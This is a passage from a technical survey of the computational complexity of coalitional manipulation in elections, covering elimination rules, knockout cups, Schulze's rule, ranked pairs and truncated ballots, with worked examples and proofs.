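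Runoffs can also make manipulation harder in unweighted elections. With an unlimited number of candidates, adding a runoff to veto changes the manipulation problem from P to NP-complete. The greedy procedure, which helps the weakest rivals first, can fail even for a single manipulator. Fitzsimmons and colleagues show this for a rule under which each voter approves the top half of the ballot, rounded up. Suppose the manipulator wants p to win and the other two ballots are a > p > b > c and a > b > p > c. The greedy ballot p > c > b > a produces a tie between p and a, and a wins the runoff. The ballot p > b > c > a produces a tie among p, a and b. In the three-way runoff, each voter approves two candidates, all three finish with 2 points, and p is among the winners.

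Fitzsimmons and colleagues constructed artificial rules that a runoff makes easier to manipulate. They found no such case among the established rules they studied.

### Other elimination rules

STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest plurality score. The same procedure can use any other scoring rule instead. Coleman and Teague proved that weighted constructive manipulation is NP-hard for all the resulting rules except the one based on veto, which in each round eliminates the candidate with the most last places among those remaining.

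This rule is easy to manipulate because the coalition never has to divide its weight. To make the candidates drop out in a chosen order, every member ranks them in the reverse of that order, with p at the top. The whole coalition then ranks the intended loser last in each round, and no other ballots could do more to eliminate that candidate. For a fixed number of candidates, the coalition can try every elimination order that ends with p. Under STV, the coalition can push a candidate out only by giving first-place votes to the others, which can require dividing its weight among them.

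Coleman and Teague call their rule Coombs' rule, but Davies and colleagues point out that Coombs' rule proper stops as soon as a candidate has a majority of first places, so the two rules can elect different candidates. The same coalition ballots work under both rules because they all rank p first and so never help a rival reach a majority. Davies and colleagues proved that manipulation with an unlimited number of candidates is NP-complete under both rules, even for one manipulator and unweighted votes.

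Two older rules use Borda scores. *Baldwin's rule* drops the candidate with the lowest score in each round, and *Nanson's rule* drops everybody below the average. Both have served in real elections, at the universities of Melbourne and Adelaide among other places. The known results for a fixed number of candidates, together with what follows from them, are these:

| Rule | Constructive | Destructive |
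|---|---|---|
| STV, plurality with runoff | NP-complete from 3 | NP-complete from 3 |
| Baldwin | NP-complete from 3 | P with 3 |
| Nanson | P with 3, NP-complete with 4 | P with 3 |
| Elimination by veto, Coombs | P | P |

Under Baldwin's rule the coalition can face the same dilemma as under STV. Suppose the fixed votes are b > p > a with weight 8, b > a > p with weight 3 and a > b > p with weight 2, and the coalition has total weight 12. All the fixed ballots rank b above p, so b would beat p in a final by 13 to 12. The coalition therefore has to eliminate b first, which requires a to score more than b. Ballots ranking a > p > b help a most, but too many of them would let a beat p in the final. If the coalition's members have weights 2, 4 and 6, they can put half their weight on a > p > b and half on p > a > b. The scores are then 26 for p, 25 for a and 24 for b, so b drops out and p beats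 a by 14 to 11. If the weights are 2, 2 and 8, either a drops out first and b wins, or a has too much support for p to win.

Stopping a candidate is easier under Baldwin's rule. A candidate who beats everyone head to head has an above-average Borda score, so Baldwin's rule, unlike STV, never eliminates that candidate. With three candidates, suppose the coalition wants to stop h and ranks h last on every ballot. If h still beats both rivals, h wins whatever the coalition does. If both rivals beat h, h loses. If only a beats h, the coalition has to keep a from being eliminated first. It can try a > b > h on all ballots, which maximizes a's Borda lead over h, and then a > h > b, which maximizes a's lead over b. If neither works, the coalition cannot stop h. In the example, either coalition can stop b if all its members vote a > p > b.

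Constructive manipulation is even easier under Nanson's rule with three candidates. Narodytska and colleagues proved that if the coalition can elect p, it can do so with p > a > b on every ballot or with p > b > a on every ballot. Surprisingly, adding elimination rounds to Borda makes the problem easier, since constructive manipulation of Borda is NP-complete with three candidates. Because the constructive problem is easy for Nanson's rule, the destructive problem is too, by the m − 1 argument.

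In Narodytska and colleagues' four-candidate reduction for Nanson's rule, p can win only through an exact tie. For K = 3, the fixed votes give 54 points to p, 60 to a and 69 each to b and c. A coalition with weights 1, 2 and 3 can rank p first and a second, and split third place equally between b and c, which brings all four candidates to 72. No candidate is then below the average, and p wins on the tie-break. A coalition with weights 1, 1 and 4 cannot split third place equally, so b or c has 71 points or less. That candidate is eliminated, then a, and p loses the final by 28 to 20. The proof relies on the convention that ties go to the coalition. For four or more candidates, the hardness proofs for Baldwin and Nanson cover only constructive manipulation.

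Under all these rules, voters submit their ballots before the first round and cannot change them. The International Olympic Committee also chooses host cities by dropping the last-placed city in each round, but its members vote again every time. In the vote on the 2012 Games, New York fell from 19 votes in the first round to 16 in the second. Davies and colleagues construct an election of this type in which one manipulator can elect p only by voting first for a, then for b, then for a again, and for p at the end. If the other voters can change their ballots too, the manipulator needs a plan that covers every possible response. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, including all of NP.

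## Knockout cups with a known or a random draw

In a *knockout cup*, candidates meet in pairs and the loser of each match drops out. The candidate preferred by voters with more total weight wins the match, as in the head-to-head contests that Copeland and maximin use. The matches form a binary tree in which each candidate starts at a leaf, match winners move up, and the candidate who reaches the root wins the election. The assignment of candidates to leaves is the *draw*. The tree is *balanced*, meaning that the number of matches needed to win differs by at most one between any two leaves. Unless the number of candidates is a power of two, some candidates therefore skip the first round.

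Like STV, the cup eliminates candidates in rounds. But if the coalition knows the draw, constructive and destructive manipulation are both in P for any number of candidates.

### Finding every possible winner

The algorithm of Conitzer and Sandholm starts at the leaves and lists, for each part of the tree, all the candidates who can win that part with some coalition ballots. A candidate x can win a part exactly when two conditions hold:

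- x can win its own half of that part.
- x can beat at least one candidate y who can win the other half.

If W is the coalition's total weight, x can beat y whenever W is greater than y's margin over x in the fixed votes. (If they are equal, the match is a tie and the tie-break decides.)

Both conditions are clearly necessary. They are also sufficient, because they do not require conflicting ballots. A single ballot, cast by every member, can meet both.

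1. Suppose x wins its half if every member casts ballot A, which ranks only the candidates in that half. Suppose y wins the other half if every member casts ballot B.
2. Let every member cast A followed by B, so that all the candidates in x's half stand above all those in y's half.
3. The order within each half has not changed, so x and y still win their halves and meet.
4. Every member ranks x above y, which is the most the coalition can do for x in this match. So if any ballots make x beat y, these do.

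A part with a single candidate needs no votes at all, so the argument can start there and build up to the whole tree.

The coalition can put its full weight behind x in one half and y in the other on the same ballot, because the two halves involve different pairs of candidates. Under STV, it may have to divide its weight between them.

The algorithm is fast because any two candidates can meet at only one point in the tree, so it checks at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Rothe notes in *Preference Aggregation by Voting* that the constructive problem is in P in both winner models. With a fixed tie-break, one run also solves the destructive problem, whereas the general argument needs m − 1 runs. The coalition can prevent h from winning exactly when the list for the whole tree includes another candidate.

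### An example with four candidates

Suppose p meets a in one semifinal and b meets c in the other. In the fixed votes, a leads p by 4, b leads c by 4, b leads p by 8 and p leads c by 2. The other two pairs are tied. The coalition has a total weight of 6.

The coalition can make p beat a, but it can't make p beat b, who would still win the final by 2. So p can win only if c reaches the final. The coalition can arrange this because its weight of 6 exceeds b's lead over c. If every member votes p > a > c > b, p beats a by 2, c beats b by 2, and p beats c by 8. Both test coalitions can do this, since only their total weight matters.

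The ballot p > a > b > c also puts p first, but it fails because b beats c by 10 and then beats p by 2.

With four candidates there are three different draws, and the two ballots produce these winners:

| Semifinals | All vote p > a > b > c | All vote p > a > c > b |
|---|---|---|
| p–a and b–c | b | p |
| p–b and a–c | a | a |
| p–c and a–b | p | p |

No ballots can help p under the second draw, because p meets b at once.

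### A draw made after the vote

In the *randomized cup*, which Conitzer and Sandholm introduced in 2002, the organisers make the draw after the voters have submitted their ballots, and every assignment of candidates to leaves is equally likely. A coalition can then only change the candidates' chances, so both problems take their probabilistic form, in which the coalition tries to raise p's chance above r or push h's below r. It still knows all the fixed votes, and only the draw is uncertain. (Uncertainty about how other people vote is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

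In the example, voting p > a > c > b gives p a 2/3 chance of winning, while voting p > a > b > c gives p only a 1/3 chance. So the constructive answer is "yes" for r = 1/2, but "no" for r = 2/3 because p can never win under the second draw. The first ballot also reduces b's chance to 0, so it achieves the destructive goal against b for every r above 0.

The draw can matter even more in larger cups. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) proves that for 2<sup>n</sup> candidates, where n is at least 3, there are sets of ballots under which every candidate wins for some draw. Only 4n − 3 voters are enough, or nine voters for eight candidates. This cannot happen with four candidates and no ties, because each candidate would have to beat at least two others. That would require eight victories, but four candidates have only six head-to-head contests.

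With an unlimited number of candidates, the randomized cup is hard to analyse even without a coalition. *Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments* (Chaudhary, Molter and Zehavi, 2024) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether some draw makes a given candidate p win, even if all the match results are known. This is the same as deciding whether p's chance of winning under a random draw is above 0. For a fixed number of candidates, an algorithm can check every draw, so any remaining difficulty comes from choosing the coalition's ballots.

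### Why six candidates are easy

With a random draw and up to six candidates, the constructive problem can be solved in polynomial time. Conitzer and colleagues proved that if the manipulators can raise their candidate p's chance of winning above a threshold r, they can do so by all casting the same ballot.

Every member can safely rank p first, which fixes the result of every match p could play. Rivals who then lose to p are called *weak*, and those who beat p are called *strong*. To win the cup, p must avoid every strong rival, so weak rivals must eliminate them.

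1. A weak rival's victory over a strong one never hurts p. Every member can therefore rank all the weak rivals above all the strong ones.
2. A match between two weak rivals affects p only if it takes place in the first round, in the other half of the draw, and the winner goes on to meet a strong rival. In that case p benefits if the winner is able to beat that strong rival.
3. Suppose there are three weak rivals and two strong ones. A weak rival who beats both strong ones should stand above the other weak ones, and one who beats neither should stand below them. Any others beat exactly one of the two strong rivals, so they are of at most two kinds. The coalition can rank one kind above the other, whichever gives p the better chance.

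The same reasoning applies to three strong rivals and two weak ones, and the remaining cases are simpler. The coalition's preferred match results therefore always fit a single ranking. The coalition can try each of the 120 ballots that put p first and, for each one, count the draws in which p wins the cup.

### Why seven candidates are hard

A seventh candidate makes room for three weak and three strong rivals, and the preferred results can then form a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues use this to prove that the constructive problem is NP-complete from seven candidates on. In their construction, a, b and c are weak, d, e and f are strong, and the fixed votes settle all but three of the contests:

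- p beats a, b and c, but loses to d, e and f.
- d beats e, e beats f, and f beats d.
- a beats d, b beats e, and c beats f. The strong rivals win all the other matches against the weak ones.

The coalition can change only the results among a, b and c, but these can decide whether p wins. In one draw, p has a first-round bye and then meets the winner of c against f, while a meets b and d meets e in the other half. Here c beats f and loses to p, and d beats e. If a beats b, a also beats d and then loses the final to p. If b beats a, b loses to d, who beats p in the final.

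Seven candidates have 315 different draws, if one ignores swaps that leave all the possible matches the same. Going through them shows that p wins under six of them whatever happens among a, b and c. It wins under one more for each of these results that holds: a beats b, b beats c, c beats a. Its chance is therefore

(6 + n)/315,

where n is the number of these results that hold. It is highest when all three do, and no single ranking agrees with all three.

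The remaining fixed votes turn this into a Partition problem. For K = 3, the coalition's total weight is 12. In the fixed votes, b leads a by 11 and leads c by 1, c leads a by 1, and every other contest has a margin of at least 25.

1. For a to beat b, every member has to rank a above b.
2. For b to beat c, at least half the coalition's weight has to rank b above c.
3. For c to beat a, at least half has to rank c above a.
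4. A ballot that ranks a above b cannot also rank b above c and c above a. So exactly half the weight has to do each.

| Coalition | Ballots, in the order of the weights | Results among a, b and c | Chance for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | a > b > c, a > b > c, c > a > b | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, each by 1 | 9/315 |
| 2, 2, 8 | a > b > c on all three | a beats b by 1, b beats c by 13, a beats c by 11 | 8/315 |

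With r = 8/315, the first coalition succeeds and the second fails. Ties cannot occur because the total weight of the votes is odd.

This obstacle is weaker than those in earlier sections. Under Borda or STV, p loses when a coalition cannot split its weight. Here the second coalition gives p a 2.5% chance of winning, compared with 2.9% for the first, and can do so with identical ballots. It is hard to determine whether a coalition can raise p's chance by the remaining 1/315.

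### Stopping a candidate under a random draw

The m − 1 argument does not apply to rules with a random element, so the constructive results do not settle the destructive problem. The 2003 table of Conitzer and colleagues has a question mark for the randomized cup with three or more candidates, and they named the case as a topic for future research. Their 2007 table omits the row. No later paper, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have addressed the question. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025) describes most work on manipulating knockouts as constructive.

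Yet a small change to the seven-candidate election shows that the destructive problem is NP-complete there too. By the formula above, p's chance is lowest, at 6/315, when b beats a, a beats c and c beats b. For K = 3, 11 fixed ballots set the margins among a, b and c. Swapping a and b on these ballots puts a ahead of b by 11, a ahead of c by 1 and c ahead of b by 1.

A coalition that wants p to lose now has to rank b above a on every ballot, and must again split its weight equally over the other two results. With weights 2, 4 and 6, the first two members can vote b > a > c and the third c > b > a, so that b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 1. With weights 2, 2 and 8, at least one of these three results is reversed, and p's chance of winning is at least 7/315. The coalition can therefore reduce p's chance below 7/315 only if it can split its weight equally. The result also holds for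 eight candidates, because adding a candidate who loses every match has the same effect as a bye for its opponent.

The destructive problem is in P for up to six candidates, the same limit as for the constructive problem, because the steps of the constructive proof also work in reverse. Each step finds which result of a match is better for p, so a coalition that wants p to lose can aim for the other result. The coalition ranks p last, the strong rivals above the weak ones, and the members of each group in the order that hurts p most. One of the groups has at most two rivals, so these choices again fit in a single ranking.

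### When the players manipulate

In sport, the manipulators are usually players who lose on purpose. A player can only turn a win into a loss, whereas a voter can help either side of any match. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, the manipulation problem for players is in P if the draw and the results of all honest matches are known. They proved that it becomes NP-hard if the results are random with known probabilities and the players choose in advance which matches to throw.

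If players can see who reaches each round before deciding, the problem is hard for every class in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP and continues with harder problems. It is in P when the number of colluding players is fixed, however many others take part.

*Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) proves that, in a knockout cup with a random draw, two players who fix their match can raise their combined chance of winning the cup by at most 1/3. No rule that always elects an unbeaten player can guarantee a lower limit. If three players beat one another in a cycle, any such rule gives some pair of them a combined chance of at most 2/3. That pair can fix their match so that one of them is unbeaten and certain to win.

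## Schulze's rule and ranked pairs

Schulze's rule and ranked pairs use every head-to-head contest, as Copeland and maximin do, whereas a knockout cup uses only those its draw produces. Unlike Copeland and maximin, they also count indirect victories, so a candidate who loses to a rival can still finish ahead by beating a third candidate who beats that rival by a larger margin. Markus Schulze proposed the first rule in 1997, and Nicolaus Tideman published the second in 1987. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian project have used Schulze's rule, while few organisations use ranked pairs.

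- Under *Schulze's rule*, a path from x to y is a sequence of candidates that begins with x and ends with y. Its strength is the smallest margin of any candidate on it over the next one. Write s(x, y) for the strength of the strongest path from x to y. Then x is a winner if s(x, y) ≥ s(y, x) for every rival y.
- Under *ranked pairs*, one goes through the pairs of candidates from the largest margin to the smallest. Each time, one places the winner of the contest above the loser, unless earlier placements already imply the opposite order. The candidate at the top of the finished ranking wins.

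Parkes and Xia, in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (2012), give an election in which the two rules choose different winners. In it, b leads c by 8, c leads d by 8, a leads d by 6, d leads b by 6, a leads c by 4 and b leads a by 2. Under Schulze's rule a wins, because the path from a to d to b to c connects a to every rival with strength 6, while every path back to a relies on b's lead of 2. Ranked pairs first places b above c and c above d, so it discards d's victory over b. b's victory over a is consistent with the rankings already fixed, so b wins.

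Winners under both rules are easy to compute if ranked pairs uses a fixed tie-break. Schulze's rule requires finding the strongest paths, which *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) explains is a standard network problem that a version of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves. For each candidate, the algorithm checks whether a detour through that candidate improves the path between any two others, which takes about m<sup>3</sup> steps in total. Ranked pairs needs a tie-break for equal margins, and fixing it in advance guarantees exactly one winner. Tideman's original version accepts every candidate who wins under some way of breaking the ties, and *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026) notes that finding the winners is then NP-complete. The results below are for the version with a fixed tie-break.

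### Electing a candidate under Schulze's rule

Suppose that in the fixed votes p leads b by 2, b leads a by 2, and a leads p by 8. A coalition of total weight 6 cannot reverse a's lead over p. But if every member votes p > b > a, p leads b by 8, b leads a by 8, and a leads p by only 2. The path from p through b to a then has strength 8, while the path from a to p has strength 2, so p is the only winner. If every member instead votes p > a > b, a wins because it leads b by 4 and p by 2.

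With three candidates, a coalition can try both ballots that put p first, but with many candidates there are too many ballots to try. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2020) gives an algorithm that solves the constructive problem in polynomial time for any number of candidates. The algorithm works out how strong each rival's path to p may be if p is to win, then builds one ballot for the whole coalition.

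Let D(x, y) be the margin of x over y in the fixed votes and W the coalition's total weight. For p to be the only winner, p's best path to each rival x must be stronger than x's best path back. The coalition can raise the strength of p's best path to x from s(p, x) to at most s(p, x) + W, which gives a first upper bound U(x) on the strength of x's best path back to p. Two rules then lower these bounds.

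1. Recalculate p's best path to x. Count each step from y to z as D(y, z) + W, the most the coalition can make of it, but never as more than U(z). If the result is below U(x), it becomes the new U(x).
2. If U(y) is below U(x), and y would lead x by at least U(y) even with the whole coalition ranking x above y, lower U(x) to U(y).

To see why the first rule is valid, suppose x has a path to p of strength t. Then p needs a path to x that is stronger than t. For any candidate z on that path, the rest of the path to x followed by x's path to p forms a path from z to p of strength at least t, so t must be below U(z). The second rule is valid for a similar reason. The step from y to x followed by x's path to p forms a path from y to p, so x's path must be weaker than y's bound.

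When neither rule applies any more, the algorithm tests whether U(x) > D(x, p) − W for every rival x. The right-hand side is x's direct lead over p after every coalition member ranks p first. If the test fails for any rival, the coalition cannot succeed. Otherwise the algorithm constructs a ballot as follows.

1. Draw an arrow from y to z if U(y) ≥ U(z) and D(y, z) + W ≥ U(z). (Treat U(p) as larger than every other bound.) Some chain of arrows then leads from p to every rival, because Rule 1 no longer applies.
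2. Choose one such chain for each rival so that together they form a tree.
3. Rank p first and the rivals from the highest bound to the lowest. Where bounds are equal, follow the order of the tree.

If every member casts this ballot, each step in the tree gains the full weight W, so p reaches every rival x with strength at least U(x). Any path from x to p either steps up to a candidate with a higher bound than x's or goes directly to p from a candidate whose bound is no higher than x's. The ballot weakens either step by W, and the second rule and the final test guarantee that the step's remaining strength is below U(x).

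In the example with three candidates, both bounds start at 8 and neither rule applies. The test requires a's bound to exceed 8 − 6 = 2, and it does. Arrows lead from p to b and from b to a, so the ballot is p > b > a.

In an example from Parkes and Xia, beating one rival and beating another require opposite changes to the same margin. With all the example's numbers tripled to suit a coalition of total weight 6, a leads b by 30, p leads b by 30, c leads p by 24, b leads c by 18, p leads a by 12, and a and c tie.

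| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting bound | 18 | 36 | 24 |
| After Rule 2 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| After Rule 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The bound must exceed | −18 | −36 | 18 |

Rule 2 lowers b's bound because a leads b by at least 24 however the coalition votes. Rule 1 then lowers c's bound because p's only strong path to c goes through b. The test fails for c, so p cannot be the only winner. The coalition would have to rank b above c to strengthen p's path to c, but doing so would also strengthen a's path to p, which runs through b and c. If c led p by only 22, the test would succeed, and the ballot p > a > b > c would make p the only winner.

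The nonunique-winner model needs only small changes. Rule 2 now requires y's remaining lead to be greater than U(y), and the final test accepts equality. With these changes, the test succeeds for the example in the table, and the ballot p > a > b > c makes p and a joint winners.

The algorithm remains fast when the weights are very large. Each bound equals D(y, z) + W for some pair of candidates, so it has fewer than m<sup>2</sup> possible values. An earlier algorithm from *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* has the same structure but lowers some bounds by only 2 at a time. That is fast enough for unweighted votes, but with 100-bit weights it could take more than 10<sup>29</sup> steps.

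### Stopping a candidate under Schulze's rule

For the destructive problem, Parkes and Xia found a test that needs only the strongest paths in the fixed votes. The coalition can keep h from being the only winner exactly when some rival x satisfies

s(x, h) ≥ s(h, x) − 2W.

No set of ballots can raise x's best path to h by more than W or lower h's best path to x by more than W, so the condition is necessary. Parkes and Xia prove that it is also sufficient by constructing a ballot that achieves both changes when x is behind. (If x's path to h is already at least as strong as h's path to x, it is enough for every member to rank the candidates along x's path in order.)

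1. Among the rivals that satisfy the condition, take one with the strongest path to h. Call this strength k.
2. On a path of that strength, find the last candidate f who satisfies the condition and whose own best path to h has strength k.
3. Put f at the top of the ballot, together with every candidate whose path to f is stronger than h's path to f.
4. Below them, rank the others so that the candidates on the path from f to h stand in the order of the path.

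The last two steps do not conflict, because no candidate after f on the path belongs in the top group. Every step on the path from f to h gains W. Every path from h to f must include a step that enters the top group from outside. That step was originally no stronger than s(h, f), since otherwise the candidate just outside the group would have belonged in it, and the ballot weakens it by W.

In the table's four-candidate election, a wins if only the fixed votes count. The strongest path from a to p has strength 18, and the strongest path from p to a has strength 12, so a coalition of total weight 6 can stop a from winning. Here f is p, and c joins p in the top group because c leads p by 24. If every member votes p > c > b > a, p's path to a rises to 18 and a's path to p falls to 12, so a loses and c becomes the only winner. The ballot p > b > c > a also puts p first and a last, but a keeps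 a path of strength 18 to p and shares the victory. So the simple ballot that works for Borda and maximin, with one rival first, h last and the others in any order, can fail under Schulze's rule.

Parkes and Xia considered voters of equal weight, but Müller and Kosub point out that the algorithm also works for weighted votes. All members cast the same ballot, so only their combined weight W affects the margins, and W can replace the number of members. The algorithm also adapts to the nonunique-winner model, where the condition becomes s(x, h) > s(h, x) − 2W. The destructive problem is therefore in P in both models for any number of candidates.

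### The dispute over identical ballots

Under Schulze's rule, a coalition with weights 1, 2 and 3 can achieve exactly the same results as one with weights 1, 1 and 4, because identical ballots are always enough. However, Menton and Singh (2012) argued in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* that identical ballots suffice if p may share the victory, but that members sometimes have to vote differently to make p the only winner.

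The example is a sketch without numbers. Two manipulators have to leave the margin between two candidates unchanged, so they rank the two in opposite orders. Candidate p can at best tie with a rival a, but another candidate d can beat a, and this is supposed to leave p as the only winner. Parkes and Xia had already proved that this cannot happen: a candidate is the only Schulze winner exactly when its path to every rival is strictly stronger than the rival's path back. A tie with a therefore stops p from being the only winner, even if d beats a.

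*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* proved that identical ballots suffice in the nonunique-winner model, with or without weights. For a fixed number of candidates, the coalition can therefore try every ranking as its shared ballot. To make p the only winner in an unweighted election, the paper's method first makes p a joint winner with one manipulator fewer, then uses the last ballot to break the ties. Because that ballot may differ from the others, the method did not settle whether identical ballots suffice to make p the only winner. It also requires a spare vote of weight 1, which a weighted coalition may lack.

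Hemaspaandra and colleagues accepted Menton and Singh's claim. They left open whether the weighted constructive problem with a unique winner is in P for every fixed number of candidates, and they also listed both versions of the destructive problem as open. Müller and Kosub settled the constructive case with an algorithm that finds a single ballot for the whole coalition whenever the coalition can make p the only winner. Parkes and Xia's earlier algorithm already covered the destructive case, since it gives every manipulator the same ballot.

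### Ranked pairs with few candidates

The same four-candidate election can have a different result under ranked pairs. If a coalition of total weight 6 votes p > a > b > c, p leads b by 36 and b leads c by 24. Ranked pairs considers these larger margins first, which places p above c, so it discards c's lead of 18 over p. As a result, p wins outright, while under Schulze's rule p can at best share the victory.

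Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that weighted constructive manipulation of ranked pairs is in P for up to four candidates, because identical ballots again suffice. They also stated that the problem is NP-complete for five or more, but this cannot be right unless P = NP, because identical ballots suffice for any number of candidates. If some set of coalition ballots makes ranked pairs produce a ranking R with p at the top, then p also wins when every member casts R.

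1. Consider any majority that R contradicts, say for v over u when R has u above v. Ranked pairs discarded it because larger margins had already placed u above v, either directly or through a chain of other candidates. All the placements in this chain agree with R.
2. When every member switches to R, no margin that agrees with R can fall, and no margin that contradicts R can rise.
3. Each chain therefore still comes before the majority it overrules. (If two margins are equal after the switch, neither has changed, so the fixed tie-break puts them in the same order as before.)
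4. No majority against R can be the first to enter the new ranking, because its chain has already ruled it out. The result is R again, and p wins.

For a fixed number of candidates, the coalition therefore only has to try the (m − 1)! ballots that put p first. With five candidates there are 24 of these, and with ten there are 362,880.

The mistake is in the reduction from Partition, which uses p and four rivals, here called a, b, c and d. Once the coalition ranks p first, p leads a and b by 4 each, while c and d lead p by 2 each. p can win only if the rule places p above c and d before it considers their leads over p. Two chains, p > a > c and p > b > d, are meant to ensure this, and they require every coalition member to rank a above c and b above d. An equal split of the coalition's weight is supposed to keep c and d tied, since a lead for either would block one of the chains.

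But the fixed votes also place c above b and d above a, by margins that the coalition cannot overturn. These results form a cycle with a above c and b above d. Even with an equal split, ranked pairs must discard one of the two results that p needs. If it discards b's victory over d, d's lead of 2 over p stands and d wins. If it discards a's victory over c, c wins. The other possible chains create similar cycles, so p loses however the coalition votes and whether or not it can split its weight equally.

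Weighted destructive manipulation of ranked pairs is also in P for any fixed number of candidates, although no published theorem appears to cover every such case. Membership in P follows from the constructive case. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-break has exactly one winner, so the m − 1 argument applies, and the coalition can test each rival with identical ballots.

### Ranked pairs with many candidates

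The two rules differ in how hard they are to manipulate once the number of candidates is unlimited. Under ranked pairs, a coalition can still restrict itself to identical ballots, but finding the right one among the m! possible rankings of m candidates is hard. Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues proved in 2009 that unweighted constructive manipulation of ranked pairs is NP-complete even for a single manipulator. Under Schulze's rule, a coalition can use the bounds of Müller and Kosub to find the ballot without searching through the rankings.

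Parkes and Xia extended this hardness result to the destructive problem by adding one candidate, d, to the 2009 construction. In the fixed votes, d beats every candidate except p by such large margins that ranked pairs places d above all of them first. Only p can then finish above d, and the coalition has just enough votes to make p beat d. So d loses exactly when p wins, and stopping d is as hard as electing p. The result holds for any fixed number of manipulators and any fixed tie-break.

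Parkes and Xia concluded that ranked pairs deserved consideration for practical use, since it shares most of the attractive properties of Schulze's rule and is harder to manipulate. Hemaspaandra and colleagues replied that this resistance is fragile because it depends on having many candidates. They proved this for unweighted elections by showing that manipulation is *fixed-parameter tractable* in the number of candidates. This means the running time is a polynomial of fixed degree multiplied by a factor that may be enormous but depends only on the number of candidates.

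### Few candidates and few different weights

For weighted elections, Hemaspaandra and colleagues gave an algorithm of this kind that is efficient when there are few candidates and few different weights in the coalition. It works for both constructive and destructive manipulation under ranked pairs. Coalition members with the same weight are interchangeable, as in the counting argument for equal weights.

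1. Introduce one variable for each combination of a ranking and a coalition weight. It stands for the number of members with that weight who cast that ranking.
2. Express every pairwise margin as a sum of these variables, each multiplied by its weight, plus or minus a constant from the fixed votes.
3. List every possible pattern by which ranked pairs could arrive at its winner, including the order in which it considers the pairs and which results it discards. The number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates.
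4. For each pattern that gives the desired result, write down the comparisons between margins that it requires, and check whether any whole numbers of members satisfy them all.

The last step is to solve an integer linear program, which means finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This problem is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that it is in P when the number of variables is fixed. With five candidates, there are 120 possible rankings, so coalition weights of 1, 2 and 3 give 120 × 3 = 360 variables. Weights of 1, 1 and 4 give 240, because only two of the weights are distinct. The fixed votes can have any number of different weights, since they enter the inequalities only as totals.

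Hemaspaandra and colleagues thought they had to limit the number of different weights because of their hardness theorem for five candidates. The argument for identical ballots shows that this limit is unnecessary, and trying every ranking is much simpler than solving the linear programs. Their method is still useful for bribery, in which an outsider pays some voters to change their ballots. A briber has to choose which voters to pay as well as how they should vote, so searching through identical ballots does not solve the problem.

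## Truncated ballots, tied ballots and single-peaked electorates

The results so far are for elections in which every voter ranks all the candidates without ties and any ranking is possible. Real ballots are often incomplete or contain ties, and in some electorates voters rank the candidates by their positions on a single issue. Each difference changes the ballots a coalition can cast, which can make constructive manipulation easier or harder. The difficulty of destructive manipulation changes less often.

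### Ballots that rank only some candidates

A *top-truncated* ballot ranks some of the candidates and leaves the others tied at the bottom. Copeland and maximin can use such ballots as they are, since a ballot adds nothing to a contest between two candidates it leaves unranked. Under elimination rules, a ballot stops counting once all the candidates it ranks have been eliminated. Positional scoring rules have three common methods for scoring truncated ballots, shown here for the ballot p > a in a four-candidate Borda election.

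| Method | p | a | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding up: the usual points for ranked candidates, none for the rest | 3 | 2 | 0 each |
| Rounding down: the lowest ranked candidate counts as second to last | 2 | 1 | 0 each |
| Averaging: unranked candidates share the remaining points | 3 | 2 | 0.5 each |

Truncation can remove the need to split the coalition. In the earlier Borda election, the fixed votes give a and b 51 points each and p none, and a coalition with weights 6, 6 and 24 could not elect p with complete rankings. If all three members name only p, rounding up gives p 72 points and leaves a and b at 51. Averaging also gives p 72, and raises a and b to 69 each. Rounding down gives p only 36, and no mix of complete and truncated ballots elects p in this election.

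Menon and Larson (2015) studied both constructive and destructive manipulation in *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*. The hardness results in the table already hold with three candidates.

| Rule | Constructive | Destructive | Change from complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, any method | P | P | None |
| Other scoring rules, rounding up | P | P | Constructive becomes easy |
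| Veto, rounding down | P | P | Constructive becomes easy |
| Veto, averaging | NP-complete | P | None |
| Other scoring rules, rounding down or averaging | NP-complete | P | None |
| Copeland, α < 1 | NP-complete | P | None |
| Maximin | P | P | Constructive becomes easy |
| Elimination by veto | P | P | None |
| STV, plurality with runoff | NP-complete | NP-complete | None |
| Baldwin | NP-complete | NP-complete | Destructive becomes hard |

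The Copeland row is for the nonunique-winner model, and the row for elimination by veto is for the unique-winner model with a fixed number of candidates.

Menon and Larson concede that rounding up is a questionable choice, because it encourages manipulators to treat every scoring rule like plurality. They find maximin more informative because it doesn't require that choice. Under maximin, naming only p gives p the coalition's full weight in every pairwise contest and adds nothing to any rival's score, so no other ballot can be better. In the earlier four-candidate maximin election, the fixed votes gave a and b scores of 20 each, c 26 and p 15. A coalition with weights 2, 2 and 8 failed to make p win in that example, but if its members name only p, p wins by 27 to 26.

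### Why truncation does not always help

Under Copeland, a coalition member who names only p does not affect the contest between a and b, but the coalition may need to change the result of that contest. Suppose the fixed votes are a > b > p with weight 9 and b > a > p with weight 3. A coalition of total weight 12 can at best tie p with both rivals, so p shares the victory only if a and b also tie. Since a leads b by 6, the members who rank b above a must outweigh those who rank a above b by exactly 6.

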